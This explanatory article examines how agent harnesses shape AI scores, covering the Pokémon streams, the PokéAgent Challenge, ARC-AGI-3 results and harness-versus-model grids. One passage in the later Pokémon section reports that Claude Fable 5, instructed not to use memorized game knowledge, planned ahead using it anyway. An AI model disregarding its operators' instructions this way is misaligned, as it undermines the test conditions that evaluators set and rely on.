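The most direct evidence that a model does the harness's job comes from run logs. The Pi harness lets a command run indefinitely unless the model sets a time limit. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra set one on most of its commands. Across two of their benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished, a failure that the other harnesses prevent by default.

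Kimi K3 is the opposite case. It often left required information out of its requests to edit a file, and OpenHands stopped 48 runs after the model repeated the same faulty request. Kimi scored higher in openJiuwen than in any other harness on all three of the study's benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to openJiuwen catching more of the model's errors. It solved 29% of the command-line tasks there, compared with 17% in the next best harness.

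Logs alone are not enough, because a model may set time limits that don't affect its score. A better test would remove one part of the harness, such as its automatic time limit, leave everything else the same, and use tasks hard enough that the model fails a substantial share of them. If the model has taken over that part's job, the score should hold steady and the logs should show the model setting its own limits. If a ceiling on scores had been hiding the part's benefit, the score should now fall.

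An average difference near zero can hide larger differences between types of task. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 coding tasks with Anthropic's harness and 50.0% with an independent one. About half the tasks went unsolved, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the similar scores. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on tasks from software projects but 23.7 points better on programming contest problems, and the two effects canceled out. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. Both harnesses were also fully equipped, so the small average difference does not show that Opus would do as well without one.

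Repeated runs are essential too. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports a study from Shandong University that ran five models in three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same agent. A suitable test of Jain's service would make the job harder until Sol failed about half of its runs without the extra layer, then compare perhaps 50 runs with the layer and 50 without it.

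## Public demonstrations of models playing Pokémon

Researchers can repeat a test 50 times when each run costs a few dollars, but one game of Pokémon can take a language model weeks. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted a whole game on the streaming site Twitch. Gemini finished and Claude got stuck less than halfway through, but Gemini also had the more helpful harness.

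Claude played Pokémon Red and Gemini played Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The player then goes through Victory Road, a cave where boulders have to be pushed onto switches, and fights a series of final battles.

### The two runs

David Hershey of Anthropic, who built the Claude stream, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". According to The Information, the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions in a run that Anthropic publicized. The public run also got no further than three badges, after more than 200,000 actions.

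Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built the Gemini stream. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives 813 hours for the first completed run and 406.5 hours for the second. Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run and left it fixed for the second. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the halved time cannot be attributed to his changes alone. The harness for the second run contained solutions to problems Gemini had encountered in the same game, so that run could not show how the agent would handle a new game.

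### What each harness supplied

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the two harnesses while both models were still playing. Zhang described his own harness on the stream's information page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025). The table combines these accounts with what Hershey has published about his harness.

| Part of the harness | Claude's stream | Gemini's stream | What it supplied |
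|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed labels | Information |
| Data from game memory | Text describing the state of the game | Position, creatures and map details | Information |
| Map | No minimap | Text map that filled in as Gemini explored | Information and memory |
| Route-finding | Tool that walked to a chosen square on the screen | Separate Gemini call that planned longer routes | Solution |
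| Past play | Notes that Claude wrote | Summary about every 100 actions | Memory |
| Critic | Separate Claude call that helped maintain the notes | Separate Gemini call every 25 turns, with suggested next steps | Help with memory for Claude, partial solutions for Gemini |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | Separate Gemini call that worked out the pushes | Solution |
| Changes during the run | Refined mainly before streaming | Frequent in the first run | Mostly general advice and new tools |

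Gemini relied on data from the game's memory more than a viewer would guess from the screen. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's report that Gemini "struggled to utilize the raw pixels" of the game. The harness therefore read text from the game's memory and put it in the model's context. When Zhang removed all images for one portion of the game, Gemini played about as well as before, so that portion did little to test its vision.

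Route-finding is harder to classify. Claude's tool was ordinary code, but it could reach only squares on the current screen, so Claude still had to choose roughly where to go. Gemini's route planner was another call to Gemini, which simulated a breadth-first search, checking squares in order of their distance in steps from the start until it reached the destination. The harness supplied the method and a fresh context, and the model worked out the route, much as GPT-4.1-mini carried out a given procedure in MAKER. Zhang added the planner partway through the first run, and Gemini then solved a maze it had previously failed to solve.

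The summaries gave Gemini a memory of earlier play and kept its context short. *Gemini 2.5* notes that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. The model could accept more than a million tokens, so it had room for the longer context but used it less well.

Zhang says he gave only one specific hint during the first run, telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Other changes were general in form, such as an instruction not to plan routes between floors, which he added after noticing that Gemini was inventing details about them. Even general advice carries information about the game when the developer writes it in response to a particular failure.

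### Why finishing did not make Gemini the better player

When Bradshaw compared the runs, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. That lead can't be credited to the model from the streams alone, because Gemini played in Zhang's harness and Claude played in Hershey's. Doing so would require knowing how Claude played in Zhang's harness or how Gemini played in Hershey's.

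Luck also affected the results. Gemini once failed a section because its inventory was too full to accept an item it needed, and Claude took very different amounts of time to leave the same cave on different attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full games, or perhaps a year of play.

*Research Notes* describes a test that put models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in similar, basic harnesses, and concludes that results depend heavily on the tools provided. Without a refined harness, models from all three companies had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. Gemini was slightly better at recognizing objects and Claude abandoned hopeless plans sooner, but the test cannot rank the models well because nearly all of them fail at the start.

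Neither developer presented the streams as a ranking. Zhang asked viewers not to "consider this a benchmark", because the models had different tools and received different information. He wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. According to Bradshaw, Hershey shared the concern that with too much help, the streams would mainly test the harness. Google employees were more willing to promote the result as a win, though one of them, Logan Kilpatrick, mentioned that the harnesses differed.

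Finishing the game does not require a language model. A reader of Bradshaw's post pointed out that a conventional program had completed Pokémon Red in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017. The streams were interesting because their models had to play without a program written for the whole game, so it matters a great deal how much of such a program the harness contained.

### Changing the model and keeping most of the harness

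In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang describes a later race between the two models in his harness. Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent in 17 days, using 1.88 billion tokens, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each model had only one run, and estimates range from twice to eight times as fast. But the gap is probably too wide to be luck, and the harness cannot explain it if both models used the same one.

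The Claude stream provides a longer but less tidy series of runs. *Claude Plays Pokemon: Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges but was stuck in the Victory Road cave after 230,000 steps. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and was then stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026) attributes the breakthrough mainly to better vision. Opus 4.7 could see the switches on the cave floor, which earlier models had failed to recognize. Before this run, Hershey had added a zoom tool and a way to store screenshots, and had allowed longer sequences of button presses, but Opus 4.7 saw the switches without the zoom tool. The critic and some visual hints had already been removed in earlier versions of the harness. According to the post, nobody was known to have run an older Claude in the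 newer harness, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

The longer button sequences also make the step counts misleading, since a model can do more in one step. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps and OpenAI's earlier o3 in 18,184. Comparing either figure with a Claude or Gemini total isn't very informative unless a step covers the same amount of play in both.

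### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shorter test that several teams and models could take under the same rules. One part is a race to defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. The game keeps running while the agent chooses its next action, so slow replies add to its time. The organizers also built a harness with a route-finding program, separate calls for battles and puzzles, and code that automatically shortens the history.

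| Player | Time to defeat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry with a language model choosing during play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness (average) | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organizers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

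Five models ran in the organizers' harness, and Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of Google's models, was the fastest. It took more actions than Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner, presumably because it replied faster. Its lead is a real advantage in this race, but it does not mean that Flash made better decisions.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. Without one, the strongest models made almost no progress, wandering aimlessly or repeating failed actions. In general-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, they struggled to keep track of how far they had got. The same kinds of models could complete the route in the organizers' harness, which was designed for the game.

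Heatz's winning entry did most of the work outside the language model. A language model divided the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. As with the AutoHarness programs, the language model finished its work before the game started. The runner-up used only reinforcement learning.

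### Small models in Pokémon battles

The other part of the challenge consists only of battles and includes much smaller models. The organizers ran three of them in two harnesses. The PokéChamp harness looks ahead through possible moves and the opponent's replies, and calls the model to help judge the resulting positions. The table gives each agent's estimated chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from a pool of language-model agents.

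| Model | PokéAgent harness | PokéChamp harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma3-4B | 25% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% |

With PokéChamp, the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, matched one with 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored slightly higher with PokéChamp than two far larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, did with the other harness. Someone who watched only the PokéChamp battles could easily conclude that the 1-billion and 8-billion models understand Pokémon tactics about equally well.

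It is unclear how much any of these models contributed, because the comparison has no version of PokéChamp that judges positions by a fixed rule. Programs with no language model can play well. None of the 16 places in the final tournaments went to an agent that relied on a language model, and FoulPlay, a search program, won one of the two brackets.

Model strength still matters inside PokéChamp. In the original tests, *PokéChamp* (2025) won 76% of its battles against the best earlier language-model bot when both used GPT-4o, so the advantage came from the harness alone. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o, it won 64%, keeping a little over half of its advantage over an even match.

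### Maps and notes

Whether these aids are fair depends on what a run is supposed to show. Zhang argues that people naturally build a mental map as they play, which current models could not do on their own, so his minimap only made up for this gap. The minimap showed only places Gemini had already visited. A person who plays with a map and a notebook is still playing the game. If the purpose is to learn whether a model can pursue a goal for weeks, a run that ended with the model lost in the first cave would reveal little.

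A person playing Pokémon has to draw the map from what is on the screen, while Gemini's harness built it from the game's own data. This prevented errors that the model would have made in reading the screen, and so hid its weakness at that task. Claude's weaker harness did not hide this problem, which is why Opus 4.5 and 4.6 spent so long in Victory Road. A harness that labeled the switches might have got them through without improving their vision.

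Even there, vision was probably only part of the problem. A viewer commenting on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* recalled that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the unusual tile, wondered what it was, and dismissed it as decoration. A player looking for somewhere to push a boulder should have investigated it. An aid can therefore hide both weak vision and weak reasoning.

Notes are easier to defend, because the harness supplies an empty file and the model has to choose what to put in it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives an example from the company's own Pokémon runs. After 14,000 steps, an early Claude Sonnet had filled 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten well-organized files and three badges. Notes can also hurt a weaker model. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon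 run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes a small local model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns, whatever the screen showed.

### How much help models need in 2026

The strongest models now need far less help than they did in 2025. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the minimap or the ready-made planners for routes and boulders, but it could write its own route-finding code. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in a "minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of attempts or the cost.

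Hu tested Anthropic's claim with a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model's summary replaced the history. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This supports the claim for the opening of the game, and Hu estimates that finishing the game would cost a few thousand dollars at most if the pace held.

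The label "vision-only" is sometimes inaccurate. Hu examined nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone. In another, the screenshots never reached the model.

Even when the harness provides no map, a model can use what it has memorized about the game. Fable 5 was instructed not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon games, but 141 turns before the game mentioned "Oak's Parcel", it wrote in its notes that it would have to collect this item. When Hu tried Pokémon Crystal, which Fable 5 seemed to remember in less detail, the model failed to cross an early route in 763 turns.

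Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how well it remembers the game. That is plausible, but Crystal also has a different map, and its route may be harder to read from the screen. Changing the geography of FireRed would be a better test, because the graphics would stay the same but the memorized directions would be wrong. If Hu is right, a model relies more on what it has memorized when aids are removed from the harness, and a small model that has memorized less would probably need those aids for longer.

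Some demonstrations still rely on a lot of help. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week. It chose from lists of options, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Its developer is open about this. Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* states, in an advertisement for his company's software guides, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The stream also shows each decision with the odds Jev assigned to the options. Choosing at random from the same lists, with the same coaching, would show how much Jev's decisions mattered.

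## One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Claude Fable 5 seemed to remember much of Pokémon FireRed, so its progress there was partly a test of memory. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a benchmark of games that its makers invented for it and mostly keep secret. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other, and the higher-scoring harness cost about a third less to run.

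### Games without instructions

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. On every turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, then sees the result. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of ten first-time players completed it. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for a competition.

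The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with h, the number taken by the median first-time player who completed that level:

level score = (h / a)²

Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an unfinished level scores zero, and a level finished very quickly scores at most 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An agent that finishes four of five levels at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, for that game. If it takes twice as many actions as a person on those four levels, it scores 16.7%. The overall score is the average across games.

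Because of the squaring, an agent can finish every level and still get a low score. If it took 1.6 times as many actions as the median player, it would score about 39%.

### A harness that deleted the model's reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

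A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each visible reply. The harness kept the replies and deleted the reasoning. Sol might work out that a certain key rotated a block and press the key, but it would start the next turn without that conclusion unless it had included it in the reply. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the evidence Sol needed to work out the rule again.

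OpenAI turned on two settings that ChatGPT and Codex already use. One keeps the model's reasoning from one call to the next, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game again on every turn. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

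The low scores had already led people to look for faults in the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays to see how the two models had reasoned. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran GPT-5.5 in a coding harness with no game-specific information, and it scored 58.12% on the public games. The two scores are not directly comparable because the games differed and the coding harness let the model run programs. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that some of the model's apparent faults came from the harness used in the lower-scoring run.

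### What the adapter changed

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) | Standard cost, rounded | Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
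| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI's July test did. ARC Prize can pass the retained reasoning back to the model but cannot read it.

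ARC Prize ran each setting once, so the 1.3-point difference between 98.6% and 99.9% means little. The harnesses differ by at least 35 points in every row, which is far too much to be due to chance.

In the bottom row, Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the effort set to none, which should have left it little or no private reasoning to retain. Much of that gain therefore probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the history. ARC Prize published only the combined effect of retained reasoning and compaction.

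Neither feature contains anything specific to the games, and any developer can turn them on for any task. By default, ARC Prize gives models no tools for running code. The adapter had no map, route planner or hints like those in Gemini's Pokémon harness, and everything it carried forward came from Astra's own play.

ARC Prize's current testing policy is to publish Standard and Provider Adapter results separately, each with a label. It does not treat either score as the only official one. In April 2026, it planned to report official scores from a bare common prompt, without what it called a harness.

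News coverage often compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, 55 points more than Sol. The change of model therefore made a bigger difference than Astra's change of harness, which added 36 points.

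The result therefore only weakly supports the slogan that Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026) attached to it, that the harness matters more than the model. The same article reports that the Prime harness scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 but 25.7% with OpenAI's Terra.

### Restoring memory or supplying answers

ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people made. This harness contains complete solutions and would be useless on a new game. The adapter is at the opposite extreme, since it only stops the model from losing what it has already worked out.

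Other harnesses are harder to classify. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without Duke. Neither game is among the three that the researchers had worked with, so Duke helped greatly on one new game and not at all on another. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless presents this as evidence that harnesses built for known games do not carry over to new ones.

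Running a harness on tasks its builders never saw is a practical way to tell whether it restores a model's ability or supplies knowledge. The replay program would fail this test immediately, but the adapter passes because OpenAI developed its features for other products and ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games hidden, although there is a small risk that they leak through the companies' servers.

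Tools for running code give a model a new ability without giving it any information about a game. Tufa Labs won first prize in the benchmark's 2026 competition with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Its harness converts each board into Python variables, which may help a small model avoid copying errors like those that ruined scores on ComtradeBench. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness with a code sandbox, and the model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code.

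### Which score describes Astra

The 62.7% score arguably understates Astra's ability. The people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, but the Standard harness prevented Astra from doing so. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness put Astra in conditions that its training had not prepared it for. With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and it must have worked out the rules itself, because nobody had given them to it.

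ARC Prize answers that a future general AI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did keep notes there, in a dense shorthand of coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. On this view, losing track of the game is a real weakness that the adapter hides. However, models were told in the system prompt published in April that their replies would carry over to the next turn, but not that their private reasoning would be dropped.

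TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while the product on sale is a model. That is fair, though OpenAI sells the two features through the same service as the model. Comparing models from different companies is a more serious problem, since each company may offer different features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" and wants the settings and costs reported clearly. For example, Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings does not show that it plays better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test.

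Both of Astra's scores are evidence about the model under the ComtradeBench audit's condition, because Astra works out the rules, sets the goals and chooses the moves in both harnesses. In the Standard harness, it must also decide what to preserve. The higher score is therefore better evidence that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, while the lower score is better evidence that it often fails to keep adequate notes. The lower score is more relevant to a developer who plans to call Astra from a simple loop.

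### One changed instruction

The adapter returned material that the model had already produced. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, October 2026) tested whether an even smaller change could help. Rodionov ran OpenAI's Codex with a folder for its files, the ability to run code, and a short script that restarted it whenever it stopped early. He compared two versions that differed by a single instruction. In the Baseline version, he told Codex to continue until it had finished. In the Stop-and-report version, he told it to work while it felt confident and otherwise to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

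No person read these reports. The script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description, as it did when Baseline stopped early.

Rodionov ran both versions, with the same code, tools and task descriptions, on ARC-AGI-3's public games, 106 mazes from the AGI Maze benchmark, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On ARC-AGI-3 he also ran two agents with help designed for that benchmark. The first, Controlled RESET, added a script to Stop-and-report that restarted a level after the game ended in failure. The second, a specialized agent from his earlier work, also sorted observations by level and attempt and required Codex to keep a written account of how the game worked. Neither contained rules or solutions that the general agents lacked.

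The table gives ARC-AGI-3 scores in percent, with the cost in parentheses, in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Controlled RESET | Specialized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
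| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Most figures are averages of three complete runs. Stop-and-report beat Baseline in every row, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The smallest gains could be due to chance. In an earlier test, almost the same specialized agent scored 96.0% with Sol at max effort, nearly two points lower than here.

Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the AGI Maze results are better evidence that it helps in general. Stop-and-report scored higher in seven of the eight AGI Maze comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the differences ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no clear direction.

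The specialized agent outscored Baseline by 26 points with the weakest setting and by 8 with the strongest. The lead was smaller there because Baseline had fewer points left to gain. The specialized agent earned 35% of the points Baseline missed with the weakest setting and 79% with the strongest.

### Why guidance helped without new facts

One of Rodionov's explanations is that an agent can have information and still fail to use it. Every agent's task description already included the instruction to restart after a failed attempt and otherwise avoid restarting. Having a script handle restarts still recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialized agent's lead over Stop-and-report. The script added no information but made the restart decision for the model, so the gain is partly due to the harness.

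The mazes provide another example. Before some runs, the agent solved seven practice mazes with the full map in view. This lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2.4 to 8.5 points in all four comparisons, so more relevant experience can evidently lower a model's scores. The same practice raised Sol's scores at xhigh effort and had mixed effects at max.

Rodionov's other explanation is that the agents reasoned more, or at more useful moments. Having to describe a difficulty may prompt the model to think about it. Stop-and-report used more tokens than Baseline in every ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze comparison, although this is partly because an agent that reaches more levels has more to play. The gains were not proportional to the extra tokens. Sol at xhigh effort gained 6.5 points with less than 2% more tokens, while at max it gained 1.4 points with 17% more. If extra reasoning helped, its timing may have mattered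 more than its amount.

The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Interrupting Baseline at random moments, with the same reminder and the same total number of tokens, would show whether it matters that the model stops when it is unsure.

### Model strength and the size of the change

An earlier study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), gave the harness a smaller role. It compared four versions of an ARC-AGI-3 agent. In the simplest, Codex kept a written account of the game. In the most elaborate, Codex had to write a working simulation, simplify it regularly and check it against every recorded screen.

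Averaged over the four versions, GPT-5.4 scored 34.4% at high effort and 48.1% at xhigh, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.5% and 72.5%. Within each setting, the best and worst versions differed by 5.1 to 14.5 points, so a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of version. The most elaborate version scored highest in every setting, once by less than a point, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many cost tokens as the simplest.

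All four versions had the same scripted restarts and sorted observations by level, so comparing them could not measure what those features contributed. In the October study, Baseline lacked both features and scored 8 to 26 points lower than the specialized agent. Small differences among similar harnesses therefore don't reliably predict the effect of a larger change.

Results for Sol at max effort on the same 25 public games show how large that effect can be:

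| Harness | What the model had | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Its visible replies and a history that lost its oldest part | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its past reasoning and a summary of older play | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's Baseline | A continuing conversation, saved files, code, images and a general description of how the games work | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's specialized agent | The same abilities, with scripted restarts and prescribed ways of organizing its work | 97.9% |

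The last two rows come from a different setup, so the score differences between rows do not isolate the effect of single features. Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions on a level, while ARC Prize normally stops an agent at five times the number of actions a human needs. Finishing a level that slowly adds almost nothing to the score, but it opens later levels that carry more weight. Sol was released after the public games, and its training data may have included material about them. That could have raised its score in every harness, so it does not easily explain why the same model scored 13% in one and 98% in another.

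## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games ranged from 13% to 98%, but those results cover one model under conditions that differed in many ways. Separating the effects of models and harnesses requires a grid, in which several models attempt the same tasks in each of several harnesses. Research teams ran many such grids in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. The harness accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variation in scores in one grid and less than half a percent in another. Most of the disagreement comes from the teams' choices of models, harnesses and tasks.

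### Splitting scores into model, harness and interaction

Suppose two models each run in two harnesses and get these pass rates:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Average | 45% | 65% | 55% |

The variance of the four scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean of 55, is 125. Each harness average is 10 points from the mean, so the harness accounts for 10², or 100, of the 125. The two model averages are equal, so the model accounts for none of it. The remaining 25 is the interaction, the extent to which a harness's effect depends on the model. Moving to harness 2 adds 10 points for model A and 30 for model B.

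If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the general rule is:

Var(B) = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

In this example, the harness accounts for 80% of the variance, the interaction for 20% and the model for 0%. The choice of model still matters, because model A scores ten points higher than model B in harness 1 and ten points lower in harness 2. The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Adding a third model that fails nearly every task would give the model a large share, even though the results for A and B would be unchanged.

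### A grid in which the harness dominated

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often affects scores on long tasks more than the choice between leading models of similar strength. They therefore want every published score to include a description of the harness. To test this argument, they ran three models twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks.

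The minimal harness adds every step to the context, uses long tool descriptions and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarizes older steps, offers only the relevant tools, gives clear error messages and retries up to three times. The full harness also has the model check its work at every step, checks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives average pass rates over the two runs.

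| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

Zhang and colleagues summarize the grid with a ratio of 7.80. They divide the average variance of a model's three scores across the harnesses (18.48) by the average variance of the three models' scores within a harness (2.37). Both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Splitting the variance in the same table into three parts attributes 88% to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction.

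The ranking of the models also changed between harnesses. Comparing each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the better model changed in six of them. Six is the maximum, because two models can swap places in at most two of the three harness pairs. But three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The grid is therefore much better evidence that the harnesses differ than that the models change places.

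Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio of 7.80 applies elsewhere, and their choices pushed it upward. They picked models that a public leaderboard had scored within 0.8 points of one another, which limited how much the choice of model could affect the results. They also designed the harnesses to differ, including a minimal one without ordinary features such as retries. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to 3.3.

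### Larger gaps for the same model

Zhang and colleagues also cite results from HAL, a leaderboard that runs agents under common conditions. HAL tests models on nine benchmarks and runs some of those benchmarks with two harnesses (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, it compares SWE-agent, a harness built for editing software repositories, with a general-purpose harness.

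Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of these tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, also a 34-point gap. The cheaper o4-mini had the largest gap, at nearly 48 points. Because SWE-agent is specialized for repository work and the other harness is not, these results do not show that two harnesses designed for that work would differ nearly as much.

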